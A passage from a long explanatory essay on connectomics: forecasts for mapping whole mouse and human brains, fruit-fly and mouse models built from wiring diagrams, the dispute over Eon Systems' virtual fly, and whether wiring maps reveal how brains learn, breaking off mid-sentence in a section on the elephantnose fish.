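| Maps compared | Doubling time | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) to male fly (2026) | 4.4 years | 2064 | 2109 |
| Half fly brain (2020) to male fly (2026) | 2.2 years | 2045 | 2068 |
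| Half fly brain (2020) to female fly (2024) | 1.6 years | 2038 | 2055 |
| Female fly (2024) to male fly (2026) | 7.7 years | 2093 | 2172 |

The last row is not a serious forecast. It looks slow because both maps are of fruit flies, which have a limited number of neurons. But it shows how little data there is behind the other rows. Even the date used for a single map can change a forecast by years. The male fly's team released its data in 2025, a year before the journal paper. Counting from the release shortens the 2.2 years to 1.8 and moves the projected date for the mouse from 2045 to 2041.

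Neuron counts also understate how much harder a mouse brain is to map than a fly brain. The MICrONS mouse sample has over 4,000 synapses per neuron, against 750 in the male fly map. If the whole mouse brain had as many synapses per cubic millimetre as that sample, it would have about 260 billion, or 2,100 times as many as the male fly map. The number of synapses in the largest fly map doubled about every 2.3 years between 2020 and 2026. At that rate, a map of the whole mouse brain would arrive around 2052, rather than 2045 as estimated from neuron counts.

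### What could speed mapping up or slow it down

The largest complete brain map is unlikely to grow steadily from the size of a fly's brain to that of a mouse's. Few brains of intermediate size are being mapped in full, so the largest map could stay close to its present size for ten years and then grow 400-fold with one publication. Partial maps will provide some warning of such a jump. Each of the two large American projects would cover about 1.2 million neurons, seven times as many as the male fly map, if its 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain contain neurons at the density of the MICrONS sample.

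Better software has already caused one large jump in tracing speed. In 2018, tracing a fly neuron through the images that later became the FlyWire map took an average of 11.2 person-hours. By 2021, with automatic segmentation, FlyWire's proofreaders needed about 19 minutes per neuron, a 35-fold improvement. Extrapolating from the maps that existed in 2018 would not have predicted this. PATHFINDER or PRISM could bring a similar jump for the mouse.

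The fly maps don't yet show a second jump in proofreading speed. At 2,000 working hours a year, the 33 person-years of proofreading for the whole female brain come to 28 minutes per neuron, and the 44 person-years for the male come to 32. These figures suggest that people's time still limited the work on the latest map about as much as on the one before. The increase doesn't mean that the tools got worse, because the male map may be more thorough.

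Costs have fallen more slowly than the maps have grown. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a finished neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, in 2025 dollars, which means the cost halved about every 5.3 years. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. If costs keep halving at the same rate, a mouse brain would cost about $500 million in 2045 and a human brain about $30 billion in 2068. These figures are probably too low, because mouse and human neurons are much longer than those of a fish larva and have more synapses to check. For the maps to keep growing as fast as they have, either budgets would have to be much bigger or costs would have to fall faster than in the past.

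A break of that size is possible. Payne expects that, once the technology and microscopes are paid for, each further mouse connectome might cost tens of millions of dollars, or even $10 million. At $10 million, mapping would cost 14 cents per neuron, about 700 times less than in the zebrafish. At the historical rate, the cost would take about 50 years to fall that far, so Payne is betting on a different method rather than on steady improvement of the current one. The work needed to prove the new method still needs funding.

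Researchers may also use better technology to make more maps instead of larger ones. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images used for the female fly map, now wants to build a pipeline for smaller, comparative projects that other scientists request, rather than look for another "Mount Everest" to map. This is a sensible choice for studying disease or individual differences, since a single brain can't show what varies between brains. But if other leading laboratories did the same, the size of the largest map would grow more slowly.

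### How forecasts have compared with results

The specific forecasts for mapping the mouse brain all require faster progress than the trend since 2020. Wellcome's target of 10 to 15 years, counted from 2023, means finishing between 2033 and 2038. Starting from the male fly map, the number of neurons mapped would have to double every 10 to 17 months. Payne's date of 2029 would require a doubling every four months. A single large project could conceivably grow this fast, because tracing a brain can be divided among many machines. But these forecasts rest on expected breakthroughs in cost or on much more funding, not on the record so far.

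In 2023 an AI safety researcher thought it not crazy to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and whole human ones in the 2030s, if everything went well. The researcher later explained that this meant only that such dates were not completely impossible. A software engineer who had recently joined the Princeton laboratory behind FlyWire replied that the hope was not crazy but was unfortunately wrong, because imaging would not scale without fundamental improvements and proofreading still needed people. From talking to neuroscientists, the engineer gathered that a mouse connectome might take roughly a decade, which was itself somewhat optimistic, and that primate connectomes might be feasible within a few decades.

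So far the engineer looks closer to the truth. Three years later, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, and even the smallest primate brains are several times larger than a mouse's. The Allen Institute does have NIH funding to trace the long-range connections of hundreds of thousands of macaque neurons with genetic barcodes, but this method shows only which regions a neuron reaches, not the individual synapses it makes there. Completing a primate connectome by the end of 2029 would now require a method far faster than any demonstrated on mammalian tissue. It is too early to judge the hope for a human connectome in the 2030s, but that would also require such a method.

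In November 2014, a group of neuroscientists published *The Future of the Brain*, a collection of essays about where their field was going, and invited readers to check it a decade later. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault did so in August 2026 in *The Future of the Brain, past and present*. Contributors from the Allen Institute had described plans to catalogue the types of neuron, the connections between brain areas and the responses of neurons to images. They delivered these datasets, which anyone can now download.

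The Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro European effort to simulate rodent and human brains, did much worse. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that if an earlier project succeeded, he could send a hologram of an emulated brain to a TED conference in ten years. The Human Brain Project removed him from its leadership in 2015 and turned partly to building software and databases. In the book's afterword, its sceptical authors had predicted a public backlash against such simulations in the 2020s, but it came about a decade earlier.

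Mineault concludes that a project with a detailed roadmap, a budget and an organisation behind it can generally reach its goals. The Human Brain Project had plenty of money, but its consortium of more than a hundred institutions was unwieldy, and it had no plan to measure much of the biological detail that its simulations needed. Mineault also thinks that neuroscientists are very bad at predicting technology that improves exponentially. They can therefore promise a result before the tools exist, or assume that progress will be limited to what today's tools allow.

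Judging by the Allen Institute's record, the projects to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain are likely to succeed if their funding holds, since they have teams, microscopes and a defined piece of tissue. Researchers have published roadmaps and target dates for mapping the whole mouse brain, but they do not yet have the budget those roadmaps require.

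## From a wiring diagram to a model of brain activity

A connectome is a static map of the neurons and connections in dead tissue. To predict what the living brain does, researchers have to turn this map into equations with values for every neuron and connection, but the map provides only some of those values. For the fruit fly, researchers have guessed the missing values or set them by training, and the resulting models already predict some simple reflexes and responses to moving images. No model yet predicts the whole behaviour of any animal, including the worm.

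### What the map leaves out

The most important missing numbers are the synaptic weights, which measure how far one spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse) shifts the voltage of the receiving cell. Electron microscope images show how many synapses join two neurons, but not the weights. Modellers usually assume that ten synapses have twice the effect of five, but according to *Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, the true relation is probably not linear.

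Modellers also have to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Software predicts each neuron's chemical messenger from the appearance of its synapses, and the modeller assigns a sign to that messenger. If the prediction is wrong, every connection the neuron makes gets the wrong sign.

Some signals bypass these synapses. Gap junctions are pores that let current flow directly between neurons, and they aren't visible in the images used to make the main fly maps. Neuromodulators and neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons release as signals) can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender. They act on any cell that has the right receptor, so a modeller would need to know which cells have it. Glia do appear in the images, but a modeller can't tell from their shapes how they alter the signals around them.

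Two neurons with the same shape, connected to the same cells, can also respond differently because their ion channels differ. One may recover faster after firing, for example, or be active without any input.

A map of a tissue sample also leaves out the neurons that send axons into it from outside. These axons form many of the synapses in a cubic millimetre of cortex, and Litwin-Kumar and Turaga (2019) warn in *Constraining computational models using electron microscopy wiring diagrams* that such hidden neurons make it much harder to infer an accurate model.

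### One wiring diagram, two behaviours

Two neurons are enough to show why the weights matter. Suppose that A and B inhibit each other through ten synapses in each direction, and that both receive a steady input of 10. In a common simplified model, their activity changes as follows:

dA/dt = −A + max(0, 10 − wB)

dB/dt = −B + max(0, 10 − wA)

Here w is the strength of the inhibition, and A starts at 6 and B at 4. If w is 0.5, the difference between them fades, and both settle at 10/(1 + 0.5), or about 6.7. If w is 2, the difference grows until A reaches 10 and B falls to 0. If B had started higher, B would have reached 10 instead. The circuit with stronger inhibition therefore stores which signal started higher, for as long as the input lasts.

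The change happens at w = 1 because small differences between A and B shrink when w is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. A connectome would show ten synapses each way in both circuits. The only difference is that each synapse in the second circuit is four times as strong.

The wiring still limits what a circuit can do. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained each of the 4,096 possible wirings of four neurons on all 65,536 logical functions of four inputs. Most wirings could compute only a small number of these functions perfectly.

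### Why the worm still resists simulation

The worm has so few neurons that any laptop could run a model of them. The hard part is finding the right equations and numbers. Researchers have measured how signals travel in the worm by stimulating some neurons with light and recording the others' calcium levels, which rise when a neuron is active. The wiring alone was a poor predictor of which neurons responded. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues take this as evidence that signals outside the synapses matter (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). A simulation built only from the worm's synapses would leave those signals out, however accurate the map.

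Jain and Lichtman give a more general reason. Evolution built the worm by accumulating accidents that happened to work, some elegant and some clumsy, so there may be no simple design to recover. In their view, understanding a circuit should mean being able to simulate its activity and predict the effect of silencing a neuron or cutting a connection. By that standard, researchers could understand a circuit through a model that nobody could summarise in a few principles.

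Researchers can use the map as a constraint and fit the missing numbers to recordings, as they have already tried with whole-brain models of the worm. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a related strategy for the fly, in which researchers would perturb neurons and measure the results to estimate an "effectome", a table of how strongly each neuron influences every other. A simplified analysis of the fly's wiring suggests that its brain activity breaks down into many small circuits with little effect on one another. If so, researchers could study the circuits separately, and a crude model might get one circuit right while getting others wrong.

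### A spiking model of the fly brain

Shiu and colleagues built the best-known model of a whole fly brain. It contains 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map, and they all follow the same rules. Each is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron: its voltage rises when it receives excitation and leaks back towards a resting level when it doesn't. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Two equations describe this:

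dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

A neuron's voltage v rests at −52 millivolts and has to rise by 7 millivolts, to −45, for the neuron to fire. The variable g is the input from other neurons. It fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, g in each receiving neuron jumps by 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between them. It rises if the sender is excitatory and falls if the sender is inhibitory.

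In a connection with 100 excitatory synapses, one spike raises g by 27.5 millivolts, but g fades before the voltage can rise by the same amount, so the voltage peaks only about 4.3 millivolts above rest. If a second spike follows 10 milliseconds later, the voltage passes 7 millivolts above rest and the receiving neuron fires. The connection would need about 160 synapses for a single spike to make the neuron fire.

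The 0.275 is the only number Shiu and colleagues adjusted. They chose it so that the motor neuron MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fired at about 80% of its maximum when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. They took the other constants from earlier fly research.

They then tested the model against living flies. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model predicted that 11 types would extend it, and ten did. Four of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect also extended it. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but most types had no effect, so predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. The more impressive result is that the model identified ten of the 14 types that extended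 the proboscis, with one false positive.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the 106 from this test, 84% did. The result also depends on the measured wiring. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with every simulation using the real map.

Some of the predictions were new. Previous research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model these neurons inhibited MN9. Activating them in real flies suppressed feeding on weak sugar solution but not on strong solution, as the model had predicted. In another test, two groups of touch neurons had many synapses onto the same cell in the circuit for cleaning the antennae, 103 from one group and 78 from the other. The model predicted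 that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed it. Counting direct synapses would not have revealed this difference, because the second group probably also activates neurons that inhibit the cell.

The model's errors are consistent with what it leaves out. In the model, every neuron is silent until stimulated, so inhibiting a neuron that has no other input does nothing. This probably explains why the model missed the effect of Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that seems to work by silencing another inhibitory cell. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that neurons need to produce neuropeptides, but only in Usnea, flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silenced. Usnea therefore seems to rely on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

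Wrongly guessing whether a connection excites or inhibits can harm the model more than a moderate error in the weights. Changing the 0.275 by 30% in either direction left accuracy at 85% or more. But the chemical messenger glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and the team had assumed that it always inhibits them. When they assumed that it excites them instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the 106-type test rose from 1% to 16%.

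These tests cover a small part of the brain. Even strong sugar stimulation activates only 455 of the model's neurons, or 0.4%. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate, and it doesn't include hunger, memory or spontaneous activity. The model is good evidence that knowing the wiring, and whether each connection excites or inhibits, can be enough to model a short path from a sense organ to a muscle, but behaviour that depends on the fly's internal state is a much harder test.

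### Using a task to find the missing numbers

Instead of giving every neuron the same properties, researchers can train the unknown numbers as engineers train an artificial network. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage V_i of neuron i follows

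τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j α σ N max(0, V_j) + V_rest + e_i

where the sum runs over all the neurons j that send it signals, and e_i is light, which only the photoreceptors receive. The number of synapses N comes from the map, and the sign σ comes mainly from data on which genes each cell type uses. Training sets the strength per synapse α, the time constant τ and the resting voltage V_rest.

All neurons of a type share the same time constant and resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types share the same α. This leaves only 734 numbers to find: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages (one cell type counts twice because its two halves work separately) and 604 synapse strengths. The method depends heavily on such simplifications, as Lappalainen and colleagues' own count shows:

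| Assumptions, added one at a time | Numbers to find |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| The same circuit repeats across the eye | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach at most five columns of the eye | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types that connect in the map do so | 55,185 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The largest reduction in parameters is possible because the fly's eye consists of hundreds of nearly identical columns. Most other brain regions are much less regular, so models built from the same kind of map would have far more parameters to fit.

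Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film, to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small second network converted the model neurons' activity into this estimate. It received activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. Backpropagation then adjusted the 734 numbers to reduce the error. The team never trained the model on recordings of fly neurons.

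They repeated the training 50 times and compared the resulting models with 26 published studies of real flies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. The median response across the 50 models was correct for all 32, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges and T5 cells the motion of dark ones.

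To find out what the training contributed, the team also tried networks with the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers. These still predicted the preference for light or dark well, but did badly on motion. Networks built only from which cell types connect, and not which individual neurons, did badly even after training. It is less clear how much the exact wiring matters. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) cites work by Dhiman in which the visual model's advantage over rewired versions mostly disappeared once all of them started training from the same random values.

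### When the same training gives different answers

Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models share the same wiring and learned the same task, but they don't all work in the same way. Real T4c cells respond to upward motion. The simulated T4c cells do too in some models, but in others they respond to downward motion, and in a third group they have no preferred direction. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group's error was the lowest, but it was less than half a percent below that of the group with the direction reversed.

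The reversal occurs when training swaps which of two cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, responds to light and which to dark. These cells inhibit T4c from opposite sides of its field of view, one from above and the other from below. Their inhibition is delayed, while excitation from the centre is quick. In the correct models, a bright edge triggers the inhibition from above. An edge moving down reaches the upper side first, so the delayed inhibition arrives together with the excitation and cancels much of it. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, and T4c responds before the inhibition arrives. After the swap, a bright edge triggers the inhibition from below instead, and the preferred direction flips.

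*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined how far such differences affect explanations of the circuit. Dhawan compared the preferred directions of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 released models with those in real flies. Only 190 of the 400 directions were within 45 degrees of the correct one. Random guessing would get about 100, so the models contain some information about direction, but a randomly chosen model is an unreliable guide. The ten models with the lowest error scores packaged with them did somewhat better, with 51 of 80.

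Dhawan then silenced the output of T4 and T5, which biologists regard as the fly's main motion detectors. In 40 of the 50 models, the network then reproduced its normal response to at most two of eight moving patterns. In two models, it still reproduced its response to at least six. These results overstate how much the models depend on T4 and T5 for their internal computation, because silencing them also removes eight of the 34 cell types from which the second network reads the motion. But the loss of those inputs doesn't explain why the models differ from each other.

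A search for small groups of cell types that could keep T4 and T5 working gave equally mixed results. The search started with the photoreceptors, the first relay cells, and T4 and T5 themselves, then added one cell type at a time. It found a sufficient group within 15 additions in 25 of the 50 models. All 25 groups contained Mi1, a well-known part of the pathway, and 23 contained TmY15, which is not part of the standard account. When Dhawan kept only the cell types that biologists assign to the motion pathways, T4 and T5 kept working in just four models.

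A researcher who had trained only one model could therefore have published a detailed and convincing explanation that another training run would have contradicted. Lappalainen and colleagues sensibly used 50 models, since agreement among them gives some idea of which predictions to trust. Dhawan still considers the models useful because they turn rival explanations into specific claims about named cells, which biologists can test in real flies.

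### How many recordings a connectome needs

Recordings of the living brain can rule out many of the wrong models. When Lappalainen and colleagues selected the models with the right preferred direction for T4c, those models also had the right light and dark preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) presents a general theory of predicting neural activity from a wiring diagram. It uses two artificial networks. The "teacher" stands for the real brain. The "student" has the same connections but different properties for its neurons and synapses, and training adjusts these to make the student reproduce the teacher's activity. Training the student to perform the same task as the teacher was often not enough to make their activity match, even though their wiring was identical. Training it to match recordings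 from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could make the activity of the remaining neurons match too, and the theory helps to choose which neurons to record.

The two neurons from earlier show how this is possible. Suppose we know the equations and the input of 10, but not w. If we record A at 6.7, w must be 0.5, and B must also be at 6.7. If we record A at 10, B must be silent. We still don't know w, since any value above 1 gives the same result, but we can predict B without it. Researchers may therefore be able to predict a brain's activity without measuring every synapse. However, a value of w that fits the recordings under one input may not let us predict activity under another, where the exact value could matter.

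Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result is encouraging because recording a small, well-chosen set of neurons is far easier than measuring every weight. But it comes from a favourable case in which the student and teacher networks differ only in properties that training can adjust. A real brain also has neuropeptides, gap junctions and other features that a student network may be unable to represent.

Sparse wiring also makes activity easier to recover from a wiring diagram. In a separate test, Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover the activity of their units from the connections and the task. The correlation between the true and recovered activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the connection strengths raised it above 0.9 in both cases. Real brains are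 sparsely wired, and methods that estimate connection strengths even approximately, perhaps from the size of synapses, could be very valuable.

### Wiring and activity from the same animal

The ideal data for such models are a map and a recording of the same brain. Among vertebrates, the larval zebrafish is the best candidate because it is nearly transparent. ZAPBench, a benchmark that Google and its partners released in 2025, contains recordings of more than 70,000 neurons from one larva. The task is to forecast each neuron's activity from a stretch of earlier activity. The first models beat simple baselines but left plenty of room for improvement.

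These forecasts do not use wiring data. The team is also mapping the synapses of the same fish, which will allow a direct test of whether a connectome improves the forecasts. If it does, the size of the improvement will show how much the wiring adds to what a model can learn from activity alone. The Fish Fire&Wire dataset makes similar tests possible.

In mammals, modellers still have to combine data from many animals. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) built a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. They used electron microscope maps for the wiring, and separate experiments for the strength of synapses and the electrical properties of each cell type. They then trained the model on recordings of neurons responding to drifting stripes, which took 6.5 hours on a single graphics processor. The trained model gave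 realistic responses to new contrasts and to natural scenes. At this scale, collecting the measurements therefore already takes more resources than the computing.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's account of its work. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

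A few days later, the company explained how the fly worked. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a combination of existing models:

| Part | Source | What it did in the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | Shiu and colleagues' model | Responded to taste and virtual dust, and triggered feeding, grooming and turning |
| Visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' model | Had little effect on behaviour |
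| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints | Moved and touched things |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies | Produced the walking |
| Link between brain and body | A few output neurons, with settings chosen by hand | Turned brain activity into commands such as "turn" or "walk faster" |

The parts exchanged information every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touched sugar, for example, the program activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. It then read the activity of a few output neurons and passed commands to the body. A real fly has over 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, where other circuits coordinate the legs. Eon used only a handful of these neurons and had no model of the nerve cord. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake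 without simulating the engine.

Neuroscientists objected strongly to the word "upload". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could have controlled the body without a nerve cord, and whether the model showed known signs of working memory, such as the activity pattern that tracks which way a fly is facing. Eon's explanation strengthened some critics' objections. According to the same essay, they accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

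Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how Brunton's team connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't contain instructions for walking. If training can supply whatever the brain lacks, realistic walking isn't evidence that a brain model is right. In a published review of *The digital sphinx*, a referee called the term "brain uploading" deceptive.

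The sphinx objection rules out the walking in Eon's video as evidence, because trained controllers produced it. The objection is weaker for the feeding and grooming, because Eon didn't train the brain model to produce them and Shiu and colleagues had already tested both circuits in living flies. But the video adds little to that earlier evidence. Running the same body with a scrambled brain to see which behaviours disappear would be a more informative test, but Eon doesn't report such a comparison in its explanation.

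The publicity also overstated the accuracy of the underlying model. The announcement republished in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure comes only from Shiu and colleagues' largest test, in which most of the correct answers were "no".

Eon itself warns against taking the fly as proof that structure alone can reproduce an animal's behaviour. Its model largely lacks hunger and other internal states, as well as the changes in synaptic weight that would let the fly learn from what it tastes.

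## Whether a wiring diagram reveals how a brain learns

The fly models leave out learning, which is probably the more valuable part for AI, because engineers could reuse a learning rule without copying any wiring. Wiring maps have helped explain learning in a few small circuits, but in those cases the researchers either knew the learning rule from recordings or had to supply it themselves.

### The trained-parameters argument

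Byrnes doubts that maps will reveal much about how the cortex learns. In his theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem steer that learning through innate drives and the circuits that calculate reward, so he expects a map of the cortex to show mostly trained parameters rather than the algorithm behind them. He also expects diminishing returns from mapping the cortex, because neuroscientists already have a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and an enormous literature on its structure.

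Byrnes expects much more from maps of the steering parts, which he describes as hundreds of circuits that each do a different job in a different way. Researchers have neglected most of these circuits, though diseases have drawn attention to some, as obesity did to those for hunger. Evolution presumably set most of this wiring, so a map would show the design rather than the results of training. Byrnes welcomes the imbalance in what maps would reveal because, for safety, he wants people to understand drives such as compassion before they can build brain-like AGI.

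Research on flies gives some support to the claim about steering. Shiu and colleagues' model got much of the innate feeding and grooming circuitry right, and Januszewski and Jain expect the male and female maps to help explain courtship and aggression. But the model failed on a cell type that relies on neuropeptides, and Byrnes himself wants data on neuropeptides and their receptors alongside any map of the hypothalamus.

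### What trained weights reveal about training

A very small artificial network shows why the claim about the cortex is plausible. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to output 5 for the input (1, 2). Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 will work. Gradient descent (changing the weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest) moves them in proportion to the input, so from (0, 0) it ends at (1, 2). A method that tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones could end at (3, 1). But gradient descent also ends at (3, 1) if it starts from (2, −1), so the final weights are a clue to the learning rule only for someone who knows the starting weights and the training data.

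Large collections of networks can partly make up for this missing knowledge. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained other programs to guess those settings from the weights. The best of these programs could identify the dataset, the method of choosing the initial weights and the optimizer (the exact formula for updating the weights) with fairly high accuracy, though not the number of examples per update. All three optimizers were versions of gradient descent, so even small differences between learning rules can be detected in the weights. But the programs only had to choose from a short list, and they were trained on thousands of networks with known histories, whereas neuroscientists have no such collection of brains.

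A general-purpose AI model without that preparation did worse. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked it what they had learned. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. In all 15 attempts on three language networks, it found the component that copies earlier text. But it guessed "English" as the training language every time, although one network had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. In the study that Kundu set out to replicate, GPT-6 Astra had named the right language in all six attempts. Neither experiment covered the learning rule. Still, Kundu's results fit Byrnes's argument, because the model could tell much more from the weights about how a network worked than about how it got that way.

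Recovering the training data is easier with weights from before and after training. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, and estimated the share of each type of text in that data. The average error was as low as 0.046 for one model and 0.104 for another. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used both sets of weights to select public texts similar to the hidden training data. A classifier trained on the selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on randomly selected texts and a target benchmark of 88%.

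Nobody can map the same brain before and after it learns something, because slicing the brain for the first map destroys it. Researchers can use microscopes to watch individual synapses grow and shrink in a living mouse, but *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) notes that no technology can yet show how the pattern of connections changes during learning.

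### Snapshots and repeated measurements

Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, tested which measurements would identify a learning rule. They trained 1,056 artificial networks with four rules: two forms of backpropagation and two more biologically plausible alternatives. For each network they recorded summary statistics, such as the median weight or the overall level of activity, at 21 points during training. A classifier given the whole sequence rarely confused the rules, and it could use either weights or activity.

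The differences appeared when Nayebi and colleagues made the measurements more realistic. A few samples spread widely over training worked better than the same number taken close together. When the measurements were noisy and covered only a small fraction of the network, weights became unreliable, while activity from several hundred units still worked well.

A connectome includes nearly all the synapses in its volume, which avoids one of these problems. But it captures only one moment in training, and the size of a synapse is a noisy measure of its weight. Several accurate maps from different stages of learning could be very informative, because weights were the best measurement when the team had only a few points in time. The eight worm maps come from animals of different ages, but the differences between them reflect growth and individual variation as well as learning.

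### Traces of learning in mouse cortex

Even a single map contains natural experiments on learning. When one neuron makes two synapses onto another, a learning rule that depends only on those two neurons should leave the synapses similar. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used such pairs in a rat's hippocampus to estimate an upper limit on how variable the learning process could be.

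In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) measured synapses between 334 excitatory neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. The synapse sizes fit two overlapping groups, with a typical large synapse about 4.5 times the volume of a typical small one. Exactly two synapses joined 160 pairs of neurons. If the sizes of the two synapses were independent, about 49% of these pairs would have one large and one small synapse, but the estimate from the best-fitting model was 18%. Paired synapses far apart on the dendrites also matched in size, so leakage of chemicals between neighbouring synapses doesn't explain the similarity. Synapses that shared only a sending neuron or only a receiving neuron didn't match.

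Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that a Hebbian rule could produce this pattern. Such a rule strengthens a synapse when its sender and receiver are active together:

Δw = η × (sender's activity) × (receiver's activity)

But backpropagation has the same form:

Δw = −η × (sender's activity) × (receiver's share of the error)

Two synapses connecting the same two neurons share both factors under either rule. The matching sizes therefore count against rules in which each synapse changes independently, but they don't show whether the cortex uses Hebbian learning or something like backpropagation.

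The MICrONS data have the same ambiguity. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) traced the outputs of 148 neurons to 4,811 partners whose responses to video they also knew. They compared these partners with neurons that came within 5 micrometres of the sending neuron's axon without forming a synapse. Neurons that responded to similar visual features were more likely to connect, and their synapses were larger. This held within and between visual areas, including for feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

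Hebbian learning would produce this preference for connections between similar neurons. But when Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images, it developed the same preference, which had been weaker before training. Removing connections between similar units also hurt the network's performance more than removing random connections of equal strength. The preference therefore seems useful for the task, and training a network to give correct answers can produce it without a built-in Hebbian rule.

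Ferreira Castro, Wilson and Cardona (2023) raised a similar caution about the fly larva in *Evaluating traces of Hebbian plasticity in the Drosophila antennal lobe*. Other researchers had shown that Hebbian learning could produce the wiring of the larva's smell circuit, but it remained unclear how much of the wiring arose that way.

### How the elephantnose fish learns to ignore its own signals

The elephantnose fish of West and Central Africa provides the best example so far of a map helping to explain learning in a vertebrate. It hunts by sensing the tiny electric fields of its prey, but an organ in its tail emits much larger pulses that swamp them. The fish's brain learns to predict what its own pulse will feel like and subtracts that prediction from what it senses. It does this in the electrosensory lobe, a hindbrain region with circuitry like that of the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts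 among the learning parts.

Researchers had worked out much of the mechanism before they had a connectome. When the brain sends the command for a pulse, small neurons called granule cells carry a copy of it to the lobe. They connect to output cells, which send signals to the rest of the brain, and to an intermediate layer of medium ganglion (MG) cells, which inhibit the output cells. An MG cell fires frequent narrow spikes that carry its output signal and rare broad spikes that control learning. Recordings in the 1990s had shown that its learning rule is "anti-Hebbian". The rule adjusts the granule cell inputs until the pulse no longer changes the rate of broad spikes.

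Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019) explained in *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* how a cell can learn this way and still transmit what it has learned. They paralysed the fish, which stopped the real pulse but not the command to produce it, and delivered an artificial pulse 4.5 milliseconds after each command. After an hour, the artificial pulse no longer affected most output cells and broad spikes, but it still affected narrow spikes.

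In their model, an MG cell receives an input S from the skin that affects both kinds of spike, another input D that affects only broad spikes, and the learned input G from granule cells. Learning continues until the total behind the broad spikes is a constant C:

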